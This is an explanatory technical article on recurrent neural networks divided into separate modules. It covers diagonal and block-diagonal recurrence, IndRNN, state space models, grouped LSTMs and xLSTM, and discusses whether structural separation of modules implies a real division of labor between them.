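# Recurrent neural networks built from separate modules

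## Recurrent networks, modules and what independence can mean

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, one item at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it carries from step to step and updates with each new item. In an ordinary recurrent network, every number in the state can affect every other. This makes the network flexible but hard to separate into parts, since no piece of the state has an obvious function of its own. Some designers therefore divide the state into modules, give each its own update rule, and cut or restrict the connections between them.

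Researchers build recurrent networks from separate modules for two reasons. First, they hope to improve performance on unfamiliar data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) argues that no learner generalizes without some built-in preference among solutions, and that a preference for small, fairly independent pieces of knowledge may help a network handle situations it never met in training. Second, they hope to be able to study the network one part at a time. Whether either hope is reasonable depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

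### The recurrent update

The plain version of the update fits on one line:

h_t = f(W h_(t-1) + U x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state after that step. Each number in the state is called a unit. The matrix U holds the input weights and W holds the recurrent weights. Row i of W gives how strongly each unit's previous value affects unit i. The function f acts on each number separately and is often tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A readout turns the state into an output, in the simplest case y_t = V h_t.

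With N units, W has N² entries, so doubling N quadruples the number of recurrent weights. W also makes these networks slow. *Kronecker Recurrent Units* (2017) points out that a computer can multiply U by all the inputs of a sequence at once, but can compute W h_(t-1) only after the previous step is finished.

Training starts from random weights. The network runs over a sequence, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Backpropagation then works backward from the loss through every step to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Over long sequences, the backward signal passes through W repeatedly and tends to fade.

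Gates ease this problem. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous state and then multiplies into some other list, to let it through or hold it back. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) first computes a candidate state c_t and then blends it with the old one:

h_t = g_t * h_(t-1) + (1 − g_t) * c_t

The star means multiplication element by element. A unit keeps its old value where the gate g_t is near 1 and takes the candidate value where g_t is near 0. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a memory cell separate from its output state, and three gates that control how much is written to the cell, how much of its contents is kept and how much is passed to the output state.

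Each gate in an LSTM or GRU has its own recurrent weights. Demeester, Deleu and colleagues (2018), in *Predefined Sparseness in Recurrent Sequence Models*, count four recurrent matrices in an LSTM and three in a GRU. Separating an LSTM's modules means removing the connections between them from all four matrices, because a gate that still receives the whole state reconnects the modules.

Modular designs also often use attention, which lets a part of a network select what to read, whereas ordinary weights fix the source in advance. The reading part computes a list of numbers called a query, and each item it can read has a key and a value. The network takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V now stand for the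 queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. If one weight is close to 1, the result is approximately that item's value.

### Cutting the state into modules

Take a network of four units and put units 1 and 2 in module A and units 3 and 4 in module B. If the modules have no connections to each other, the recurrent matrix looks like this:

```
      | w11  w12   0    0  |
W  =  | w21  w22   0    0  |
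      |  0    0   w33  w34 |
      |  0    0   w43  w44 |
```

This is block-diagonal recurrence. If w12, w21, w34 and w43 are also zero, the recurrence is diagonal, and each unit receives only its own previous value. *Rethinking Full Connectivity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls the block version GroupRNN and credits it with reducing computation and allowing the groups to specialize.

Dividing a recurrent network's state into separate modules reduces computation by removing the recurrent weights between modules. A fully connected state of 600 units has 600 × 600 = 360,000 recurrent weights, while six modules of 100 units have 6 × 100 × 100 = 60,000, one sixth as many. In general, k equal modules keep 1/k of the recurrent weights. The fraction is the same for an LSTM, but both totals are four times larger (1,440,000 and 240,000). The input and readout weights don't change, so the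 proportional reduction for the whole network is smaller.

The same fraction appears in an argument for building modules in from the start. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) imagine data that come from k independent processes. If an ordinary network gives each process an equal share of its units, it must set every weight between shares to exactly zero to keep the processes separate. These weights make up (k−1)/k of the total, which is half for two processes, five sixths for six and 99% for a hundred. Gradient descent has no particular tendency to reach exact zeros, so with limited data some of these weights will stay nonzero, and information about one process will leak into the memory of another. In a block-diagonal matrix, these weights are already zero before training begins.

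This argument is weaker for networks than for units, because it assumes that each process has its own units, and a process can also sit in a combination of units. The linear case, where f is the identity, shows this. An appendix to *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025) writes the recurrent matrix as P J P⁻¹, with J block-diagonal. In the new coordinates P⁻¹h, which mix the old units, the state splits into groups of variables that evolve without affecting each other, even if the original matrix has no zeros. *ParaRNN* (2026) shows that, after such a change of coordinates, two-by-two blocks are enough to approximate a general recurrent matrix arbitrarily closely.

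With a nonlinear f the equivalence is only approximate, because f acts on each unit separately, not on mixtures of units. Even so, a network without any cuts may keep its processes well separated, and a block-diagonal matrix is weak evidence that the blocks do separate jobs, because so many matrices are close to block-diagonal in some coordinates. With a cut, though, the designer knows where the boundary is.

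### Three kinds of independence

Structural independence is the absence of direct connections between modules. It can be checked by confirming that the weights between modules are zero in W and in the recurrent matrices of the gates.

Dynamical independence concerns the state as it changes: a module's next state, given the outside input, does not depend on the other modules' states. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, give a general definition for processes with some randomness in them. A process Y is dynamically independent of a system X, in an environment E, if the history of X adds nothing to the prediction of Y once the histories of Y and E are known. They measure the departure from this condition as a difference between two uncertainties:

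T(X→Y | E) = H(Y_t | past of Y and E) − H(Y_t | past of X, Y and E)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and T is zero exactly when Y is independent. For a modular network, Y is one module, X is the whole hidden state and E is the input. A trained network usually has no randomness, and Barnett and Seth note that the formula then breaks down. In that case, the definition suggests testing independence directly by holding the input and the module's own state fixed, changing the other modules' states, and seeing whether the module's next state changes.

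In a single recurrent layer, cutting all connections between modules is enough to make them dynamically independent. Module A's update is then h_A,t = f(W_A h_A,t-1 + U_A x_t), which contains no term from module B. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) keep some cross-connections between two modules, which adds one term inside f, a sparse matrix times the other module's previous state. A single nonzero entry in that matrix breaks the independence. Feeding the network's output back as input also breaks it, as when a text generator takes its own last word as its next input, because B can then affect A through the output.

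Functional independence means that each module performs its own task and that disturbing one leaves the others' tasks intact. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses the term this way to describe switching off one module of a network while the others keep making their decisions. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) borrow a stricter standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which removing module A impairs one task but not another, and removing module B does the reverse. An effect in only one direction could simply mean that one task is easier to disrupt.

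The four-unit network is large enough to show the first two kinds of independence holding while the third fails. Let f do nothing, to keep the arithmetic simple, and feed the network two streams of numbers, p and q. The task is to output, for each stream, the running total and the total one step earlier. One module can do this for one stream: its first unit adds the new number to its own old value, and its second unit copies the first unit's old value. The recurrent matrix is then

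```
      | 1  0  0  0 |
W  =  | 1  0  0  0 |
      | 0  0  1  0 |
      | 0  0  1  0 |
```

In the arrangement a designer would hope for, A receives p and B receives q. Now leave W alone and change only the input weights, so that A receives p + q and B receives p − q. The readout can still recover the total for p, as half the sum of the two modules' totals, and the total for q, as half the difference. After two steps with p = 3, 1 and q = 2, 5, the two networks look like this:

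| Input to the modules | A holds | B holds | Totals for p and q | Totals after zeroing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p to A, q to B | 4, 3 | 7, 2 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 0 |
| p + q to A, p − q to B | 11, 5 | −3, 1 | 4 and 7 | 5.5 and 5.5 |

Both networks are right on every sequence, so a loss that depends only on the outputs cannot favor one over the other. In both, no weight joins A to B and neither module's next state depends on the other's. Yet in the second network the loss of B ruins both totals. (The trick needs the modules to share a rule. If B's total faded by half at each step, no readout could recover an unfaded total for p from the mixture, which is some reason to expect modules with different rules to be harder to entangle.)

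The two jobs in the second network can still be separated by combinations of units, one carrying p and another carrying q, though not by the designer's division of the network. Saha and colleagues similarly found that, in trained networks with tanh units, removing suitably rotated combinations of units clearly separated two unrelated tasks, whereas removing groups of units did not.

The failure also occurs outside toy arithmetic. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained pairs of densely connected modules with few links between them and found that the modules often did overlapping work even when the wiring was strongly modular. Conversely, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) report in *Growing Brains* that ordinary recurrent networks that learn tasks with shared components can develop clusters of units with common functions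 without corresponding clusters in the wiring.

### How separated modules stay coupled

Cutting W closes one channel between modules and leaves four others open.

The modules may share an input. Demeester and colleagues distinguish parallel networks that all receive the whole input from fully isolated ones that each receive a slice. They recommend the former, because isolation stops a slice of the input from influencing any other part of the state. Separate inputs are better when the modules are meant to do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman gave their modules pairs of handwritten digits to recognize, and the modules specialized substantially less when both received both digits. With this shared input, they divided the work mainly when each was too small to recognize two digits by itself. Even with separate inputs, the modules did not specialize when the two digits were usually the same.

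Later layers combine the outputs of modules that are separate in earlier layers. *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2019) depends on this, since its units are independent within a layer and exchange information only through the next one. The first layer's modules remain dynamically independent, but anything the second layer computes from modules A and B together depends on both, so removing A disturbs all of it.

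A shared readout made the sum-and-difference arrangement possible, but its effect in practice is less clear-cut. Béna and Goodman found that modules specialized more with a common readout than with separate readouts that competed to give the answer. When the readouts competed, one module often came to determine the answers, so it had to recognize both digits.

The shared training loss is the easiest channel between modules to overlook, because it operates only during training and does not appear in the wiring. Suppose the output is the sum of two modules' contributions, o_A + o_B, the target is d, and the loss is (d − o_A − o_B)². The gradient for A's contribution is −2(d − o_A − o_B), which depends on o_B. If the target is 10, A contributes 6 and B contributes 0, training pushes A up. If B contributes 7 instead, the sum is 13, and training pushes A down, away from the target. Jacobs, Jordan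 and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described this as a strong coupling between otherwise separate networks that tends to result in many of them being used for each case. They proposed comparing each network's output with the target separately and weighting each error by the probability of choosing that network for the case. The other networks can then change the size of the push but not its direction.

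Coupling modules through a shared loss can harm learning. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied two encoders, one for each type of input, connected only by a summed output and a common loss. It proved, for a simplified data model, that only some of the encoders learn adequate features, and that the random starting weights help determine which. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained under a joint loss shifted their outputs in opposite directions that cancelled in the average. Five image classifiers of the same standard design reached 62.7% accuracy when trained jointly and 68.1% when trained separately. These networks were not recurrent, but the mechanism requires only a combined output and a single loss, which most modular recurrent networks have.

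Separate losses are the obvious remedy, and *Detached and Interactive Multimodal Learning* (2024) uses them to stop encoders from competing. In the four-unit network, a loss on p's total that is computed from module A alone would rule out the sum-and-difference arrangement. However, separate losses require the designer to know in advance which job each module should do and to have a target for each job.

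The designer of a modular network therefore has several choices to make. The state can be divided into single units or into blocks of various sizes, provided the network can still do the task. Each module can update at every step, on a slower schedule, or only when the input is relevant to it. The modules can be unconnected, connected by a few weights, or connected through a narrow shared channel. After training, the designer must choose how to test whether the modules do separate jobs and how to use the division in analysis, for instance by removing a module or replacing its state with one from another input.

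## Dividing the state into single units: diagonal recurrence

The smallest module a designer can mark off is a single unit. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, built recurrent layers entirely from such modules. They replaced the recurrent matrix W with a list w that holds one weight per unit:

h_t = f(w * h_(t-1) + U x_t)

Unit i computes h_i,t = f(w_i h_i,t-1 + U_i x_t), where U_i is row i of the input weights. A layer of 600 units has 600 recurrent weights instead of the 360,000 that a full recurrent matrix would have.

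Li and colleagues saw two problems with ordinary recurrent networks. The recurrent connections entangle all the units, so one unit's activity reveals little about its role. The gradients also tend to vanish or explode over long sequences. IndRNN addresses the second problem more completely than the first.

### One weight controls the gradient

Suppose the loss depends on unit i at step T, and training has to adjust what the unit did at an earlier step t. The gradient between the two steps contains the factor

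∂h_i,T / ∂h_i,t = w_i^(T−t) × f′_(t+1) × … × f′_T

where each f′ is the slope of f at one of the steps in between. Li and colleagues mostly used the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 while the unit is active, so the whole product reduces to w_i^(T−t).

A weight of 0.99 keeps about 37% of a value after 100 steps, but only 0.004% after 1,000. To keep half after 1,000 steps, the weight must be 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.9993. A weight of 1.01 multiplies the value by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

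These powers lead directly to bounds on the weight. If ε is the smallest gradient that still teaches the unit something and γ is the largest that training can tolerate, then

ε^(1/(T−t)) ≤ |w_i| ≤ γ^(1/(T−t))

For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 and γ = 2, the weight must lie between 0.9954 and 1.0007. The upper bound applies to every unit, because one exploding gradient is enough to disrupt training, but the lower bound applies only to units that need a long memory. A unit with a weight near zero can still respond usefully to the current input, and its vanishing gradient does not affect its neighbors. The 2019 sequel, *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, therefore enforces only the upper bound. On sequences of 20 steps, even the upper bound made little difference, with accuracy at recognizing human actions of 80.8% with γ = 1 and 80.2% with no bound.

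A full recurrent matrix has no equally simple control. Its long-run behavior depends on its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not turn, and a small change in one weight can move them a long way. Take this matrix for two units:

```
| 0.9   1  |
|  0   0.9 |
```

The recurrent matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9, so the state fades. If training changes the zero to 0.04, the larger eigenvalue rises to 1.1 and the state explodes. In a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the diagonal weights, so changing a weight by 0.04 changes its eigenvalue by 0.04.

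### The 2018 and 2019 experiments

Li and colleagues first tried IndRNN on the adding problem, a standard test of long memory. The network reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, along with markers that flag two of them, and must output their sum at the end. Always outputting 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. With sequences of 1,000 steps, an LSTM with 67,000 parameters could not reduce its error, while a two-layer IndRNN with 17,000 parameters learned the task quickly. IndRNN also learned it at 5,000 steps.

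The task suits the design because no unit needs another unit's previous state. A first-layer unit that computes ReLU(number + marker − 1) outputs the number if it is flagged and zero otherwise, and a second-layer unit with a recurrent weight of 1 adds up these outputs.

The other tests were less tailored. In one, the network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, then identifies the digit. A harder version shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way. In another test, the network predicts the next character of newspaper text and is scored in bits per character (lower is better).

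| Task | Plain LSTM | Best IndRNN, 2018 | Best IndRNN, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, error | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Digits with shuffled pixels, error | 12% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Text, bits per character | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.16 |

The plain LSTM is a weak baseline here. An LSTM with two added training techniques had already reached 4.1% on shuffled digits, and another LSTM variant had reached 1.19 on text. The IndRNNs were also much deeper than a typical LSTM of the time, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to diagonal recurrence alone.

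One of the main results in *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* is that IndRNN became more accurate with more layers. On recorded body movements from 60 kinds of action, its accuracy rose from 77.2% with four layers to 80.4% with six and 83.3% with a hundred. The hundred-layer network used shortcuts that carry signals past layers. LSTM accuracy fell from 67.9% with two layers to 58.5% with six. A one-layer IndRNN also trained about 13 times faster than a one-layer LSTM on sequences of 1,024 steps.

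### From IndRNN to state space models

Diagonal recurrence became common a few years later through a different line of work, state space models. These come from control theory and describe the hidden state with a differential equation, dh/dt = A h + B x. Sampling the equation at regular intervals gives a recurrent network without the function f, in which the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a matrix times the input. S4, an influential early version for deep learning, gave A an intricate structure. *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (2022) replaced it with a diagonal matrix, and *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) simplified the design further. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024), an overview written for control theorists, credits these two designs with the change to diagonal matrices.

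In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) approached the same design by modifying a recurrent network, without citing IndRNN. They started with a six-layer tanh network and changed one thing at a time. On color images read pixel by pixel, this network classified 69.9% correctly. Removing tanh from the recurrence, while keeping nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones, raised accuracy to 72.2%. Making the recurrent matrix diagonal raised it to 86.5%, and further changes to the starting values and scaling raised it to 89.0%. They named the result the linear recurrent unit.

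The diagonal weights are complex numbers. Each unit's state is a point in a plane, and at each step the unit's weight λ multiplies the point's distance from the origin by |λ| and rotates the point by a fixed angle. With |λ| = 0.99 and an angle of 18 degrees, the point completes a turn every 20 steps, and its distance from the origin falls to 37% of its initial value after 100. Orvieto and colleagues write the weight in a form that keeps |λ| below 1 throughout training, so they don't need to impose a separate upper bound as Li and colleagues do. *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (2024) notes that the same layer has two-by-two blocks when written in real numbers. Each "single" unit is therefore strictly a module of two numbers.

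The design is popular mainly because it is fast. Suppose one step multiplies a value by a₁ and adds b₁, and the next multiplies it by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they multiply it by a₂a₁ and add a₂b₁ + b₂, which is a single step of the same form. A computer can therefore merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, instead of working through the sequence in order. With N units, merging two steps takes about N³ multiplications for full matrices but only about N for diagonal ones. Orvieto and colleagues' diagonal networks trained about eight times faster than a fully connected ReLU network. This merging rule does not hold when f is nonlinear, but *ParaRNN* has since trained nonlinear GRUs and LSTMs with diagonal or nearly diagonal recurrence in parallel, at speeds comparable to those of linear models.

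*Mamba* (2023) lets the network compute its decay rates from the current input, so it can keep some items and discard others. Unlike the gates of an LSTM, these rates depend only on the layer's input, so the units remain dynamically independent.

By 2026 diagonal recurrence was common practice. *Motif-Mamba* (2026) describes a diagonal matrix as the usual choice in practical state space models. The survey by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, finds such models in language, speech, vision and time-series work, often in hybrids with attention, which is still better at exact retrieval. One of these hybrids, the language model Jamba, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. *Parallel Scan Recurrent Neural Quantum States for Scalable Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the linear recurrent unit to quantum physics, and *Rotation-free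 Online Handwritten Character Recognition Using Linear Recurrent Units* (2026) applies it to handwriting. Some recent designs add connections between units to track more complicated states. Still, the state of a recurrent language model today may well consist of structurally independent units, which the designers chose for speed.

### What one unit reveals

Memory length is the easiest property to read from a diagonal unit. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) measures it as the number of steps after which the response to a single input has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial value. For a fixed weight w, this is −1/ln|w|, which gives about 1.4 steps for a weight of 0.5, 9.5 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. When the weight changes with the input, no single number describes the unit's memory length. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) shows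 that the fraction of an earlier item that remains is then the product of all the weights since, so the same unit can have a much longer memory on one text than on another.

*Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* plots the trained weights of a six-layer network for the body-movement task. In the first layers, the weights clustered near 0 and near 1. In the later layers, most were close to 1. Few weights in any layer were near 0.5. The early layers thus combined immediate responses with long memories, while the later ones mainly accumulated input over time. Some weights became negative during training, although all had started positive, and the paper gives no intuitive explanation of what these negative weights do.

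A partial answer is to treat the unit as a one-dimensional map, a rule that takes one number to the next. If a ReLU unit starts at zero and receives a constant input of 1, a recurrent weight of 0.5 produces the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2. A weight of −0.5 produces 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on toward 0.67. The first unit builds up slowly, while the second responds most strongly when the input begins. An analyst can draw such a map for any unit of this kind at any constant input, but not for a unit whose next value depends on 599 others.

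The map also reveals memory that the decay formula misses. A tanh unit with a weight of 2 and no input settles near either 0.96 or −0.96, depending on its starting sign, and stays there. It stores one bit indefinitely even though its gradient fades quickly. (A bound of 1 on the weight rules out this kind of switch.)

The analyst knows precisely how long a unit keeps information, but has to work out separately what that information is and which parts of the network use it. The unit's input is U_i x_t, a weighted sum of everything the layer receives, and in a deep network the layer below has already mixed that material. The next layer, or the readout, then mixes all the units again.

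Few studies have looked at individual units in trained diagonal networks. Li and colleagues examined their IndRNN on the 5,000-step adding problem and found that first-layer units mostly picked out the flagged numbers, while one second-layer unit accumulated them. They then removed every other second-layer unit and retrained only the two numbers that convert the remaining unit's value into an answer. The network still solved the task. Because the units in a layer are independent, removing the others could not change how the remaining one behaved. But the second layer had only one job, so the result is not evidence that several jobs would be divided among units.

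Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained a diagonal state space model on a harder task, identifying the longest of three signals separated by delays. The model was 88% accurate. During the delays, 21% of its units behaved like time cells, which are neurons that become active at a particular moment. Another 62% had activity that rose or fell steadily.

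Lu and colleagues trace both of these apparently distinct roles to the same rotation. If a unit's point crosses the positive horizontal axis during the delay, its activity peaks at the crossing and the unit looks like a time cell. If the point moves from one side to the other, the activity looks like a ramp. When they lengthened the delay from 30 steps to 100, the units became active in a different order, so a unit's apparent role depended on the length of the delay.

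Training also contributed little to the pattern, which was present beforehand. During training, the recurrent weights changed by only about 9%, compared with roughly 100% for the input weights and 220% for the readout weights. A network with random starting weights reached similar accuracy without an orderly sequence.

Lu and colleagues also removed units and found that losing any single one made no significant difference. When they removed the fastest-rotating units first, the network could lose about 20 of its 50 units before its accuracy dropped. Accuracy dropped at once when they removed the slowest first.

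### A division of labor or a choice of axes

A deeper reason not to treat diagonal units as natural parts of a network is that almost any fixed linear recurrence becomes diagonal after a change of coordinates. In the two-unit module from the earlier running-total example, the first unit holds the running total and the second holds the previous total, which it copies from the first. Because the second unit depends on the first, the recurrent matrix is not diagonal. It becomes diagonal if the second unit instead stores the difference between the two totals. This difference is the latest input, so the second unit needs no memory and no connection from the first. After the inputs 3 and 1, the original state is (4, 3) and the new one is (4, 1). In the new state, the first number has a recurrent weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0. The readout recovers the previous total by subtracting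 the second number from the first.

In general, the change of coordinates from the previous section works with single units in place of blocks: W = P Λ P⁻¹, where Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues. With z_t = P⁻¹h_t as the new state, the linear update becomes

z_t = Λ z_(t-1) + P⁻¹U x_t,  y_t = V P z_t

The connections between units have moved into the input weights and the readout, and the outputs are identical. Complex numbers are necessary because some matrices rotate the state, which no real diagonal matrix can do.

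A few matrices cannot be diagonalized, such as the one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Orvieto and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to the weights makes them diagonalizable, but the result can be awkward to work with. For example, if the last entry of that matrix is changed to 1.001, P⁻¹ contains entries of 1,000, and the network has to represent a modest quantity as the small difference between two huge ones.

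A diagonal layer and a fully connected linear layer can therefore do the same computation. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) calls each complex unit an "independent recurrent module" but notes that the layer is functionally equivalent to a fully connected one. As with blocks, the separateness of single units is little evidence of a division of labor.

If all the diagonal weights differ, the diagonal coordinates are unique apart from their order and scale. The sum-and-difference trick from the previous section then fails because the units no longer share a rule. When two weights are equal, any mixture of their units works equally well, and when they are close, the distinction between the units and their mixtures is weak in practice. Diagonal units therefore correspond to rates of decay and rotation. A job that requires several rates will be spread over several units, and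 two jobs that require the same rate can share units.

The choice of axes can also affect learning. Orvieto and colleagues gave their diagonal network the same distribution of starting eigenvalues as the fully connected one, but it reached 86.5% accuracy on the image task, compared with 72.2% for the fully connected network. Since the two can express the same functions, the gain must come from the solution gradient descent finds.

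The argument is again only approximate when f is nonlinear. Li and colleagues prove that a two-layer IndRNN can reproduce an ordinary recurrent network when f is linear, but they leave the nonlinear case open.

The argument also fails when the recurrent matrix depends on the input, as it does in Mamba. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*. A fixed matrix needs one change of coordinates, but an input-dependent network has a different matrix for each input, and a single change of coordinates P must make them all diagonal. Diagonal matrices commute, meaning their product is the same in either order, and changing coordinates preserves this property, so such a P exists only if the original matrices also commute.

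Many useful operations give different results when their order changes. If a ball starts under the first of three cups, swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third moves it to third place. Doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to second. Because the order matters, no choice of axes makes both swaps diagonal. Keeping the units separate therefore restricts what one layer can compute in a network with input-dependent weights, whereas in a network with fixed linear weights it is almost entirely a matter of coordinates.

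## Dividing the state into blocks: grouped and block-diagonal LSTMs

Dividing the state into blocks of several units keeps some of the connections that diagonal recurrence removes. Each unit receives the previous values of the units in its own block, but not those of units in other blocks. Researchers have mostly divided LSTMs this way to make them smaller and faster, so their experiments measure size, speed and accuracy rather than what each block does.

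### The group LSTM

*Factorization Tricks for LSTM Networks* (Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, 2017) splits the input and the state into k slices each, and uses a separate LSTM for each input slice and its matching state slice.

An ordinary LSTM layer joins its input and its previous state into one list and multiplies the list by a single large matrix to produce the three gates and the candidate content. If the input and the state have 1,024 numbers each, the matrix maps 2,048 entries to 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 outputs, which takes 2,048 × 4,096 = 8.4 million weights. A grouped LSTM splits both the input and the state into k equal groups, each with its own smaller matrix. With k = 4, each group reads 256 input numbers and 256 state numbers and produces 1,024 outputs, which takes 512 × 1,024 = 0.52 million weights. The four groups together have 2.1 million weights. The total falls by a factor of k because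 grouping reduces the input weights as well as the recurrent ones.

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg trained two-layer networks to predict the next word in the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large standard collection of text. They trained each network for a week on the same machine with four graphics processors (GPUs). The usual score for this task is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word (lower is better).

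| Network | Perplexity | Parameters in the LSTM layers | Words per second | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut | 35.1 | 151 million | 33,800 | 0.99 million |
| 2 groups | 36.0 | 84 million | 41,700 | 1.37 million |
| 4 groups | 40.6 | 50 million | 56,000 | 1.13 million |
| 8 groups | 39.4 | 34 million | 58,500 | 0.85 million |

Using two groups removed 44% of the parameters and raised perplexity by 0.9. The results for four and eight groups are harder to interpret, because four groups did worse than eight and both networks completed fewer training steps than their speed implies. If every step covered the same number of words, the eight-group network should have completed about 1.7 million steps in a week, twice the number in the table. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from less training rather than from the grouping.

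Kuchaiev and Ginsburg also tried replacing the large matrix with the product of two thinner ones, which reduces the number of weights without dividing the state into groups. This network had 52 million parameters, about as many as the four-group network, and reached a perplexity of 36.3. Dividing the state may therefore worsen perplexity by more than the loss of weights alone would, but the undivided network also completed far more training steps.

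The groups are not dynamically independent modules, even though their gates have block-diagonal weights. In these networks, each layer has a memory of 8,192 numbers, which a further matrix, the projection, compresses into a state of 1,024. The published parameter counts match a projection that is not divided into groups, with 16.8 million weights across the two layers in every version. This is also why using two groups doesn't halve the total. Each slice of the state therefore mixes the memories of all the groups, so the slice a group receives at the next step carries information from every other group.

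### Rearranging the units

In *Efficient Sequence Learning with Group Recurrent Networks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2018) treat the separation between groups as a problem. If group A in the second layer receives input only from group A in the first, information from A and B can't be combined before the readout. A full matrix between the layers would fix this but add N² weights for N units. Gao and colleagues instead shuffle the units in a fixed way, which adds no weights and takes almost no time. They write the groups as the rows of a table and read it column by column. If units 1 and 2 are in group A and units 3 and 4 are in group B, the new order is 1, 3, 2, 4.

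They apply this shuffle between layers and also between time steps. Shuffling between layers leaves the modules within each layer dynamically independent, since it only changes what the next layer reads. Shuffling between time steps removes that independence. Group A now reads the previous values of units 1 and 3, and group B reads those of units 2 and 4:

```
      | w11   0   w13   0  |
W  =  | w21   0   w23   0  |
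      |  0   w32   0   w34 |
      |  0   w42   0   w44 |
```

The matrix has eight nonzero weights, as many as the block-diagonal matrix for the same four units, but half of them now connect different groups. Information from any unit can reach every other unit within two steps. The groups still make the arithmetic efficient, but an analyst can't treat them as separate modules.

Because the shuffle adds no weights, comparing networks with and without it shows fairly cleanly how much separation hurts performance. Gao and colleagues made this comparison on the Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection on which an undivided LSTM reached a perplexity of 78.4.

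| Groups | Perplexity without shuffling | Perplexity with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 86.6 | 82.6 |

Complete separation worsened results by about four points in both cases. With shuffling, a two-group network of 48 million parameters nearly matched the undivided network of 66 million. However, Gao and colleagues turned both kinds of shuffling on or off together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss shuffling between layers alone would recover. A network with only that kind of shuffling would be more useful for analysis.

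### Heads in xLSTM

Block-diagonal recurrence returned in xLSTM, a family of language models that Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, built from two new kinds of LSTM layer. The sLSTM layer is the closer of the two to the original. With f_t, i_t and o_t as gates and z_t as the candidate content, each unit computes

c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t z_t,  n_t = f_t n_(t-1) + i_t,  h_t = o_t c_t / n_t

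The gate i_t is an exponential, so it can be much larger than 1. The ratio c_t / n_t is a weighted average of what the unit has stored, and a new item with a very large i_t can displace everything before it. An ordinary LSTM has more trouble revising a stored value.

The sLSTM divides its units into heads, a term borrowed from attention layers that run several smaller attention operations in parallel. The recurrent matrices for the candidate and all three gates are block-diagonal, with one block per head.

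Accounts differ on how much of the input each head reads. Kraus, Divo and colleagues (2024), whose forecasting model *xLSTM-Mixer* is built from sLSTM layers, describe input weights that act across the whole input, so the heads are separate only in their recurrence. But in Beck and colleagues' detailed diagram of the sLSTM block, the input passes through a block-diagonal layer with the same four blocks as the recurrence, so each head reads only its own quarter of the layer's input, much as in the group LSTM.

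The more important difference from the group LSTM is that between steps, an sLSTM head's state returns only to that head, with no projection or shuffle to mix it with the others. Full layers combine the heads afterward and pass the result to the next block. Given the layer's input, each head's state therefore evolves independently of the others.

The other kind of layer, the mLSTM, stores a matrix instead of a list of numbers. It computes its gates from the current input alone, so it can process all steps of a training sequence in parallel. At each step it multiplies every entry of the matrix by the same gate and adds a term that depends only on the input. Its recurrence is therefore diagonal, like that of the state space models in the previous section.

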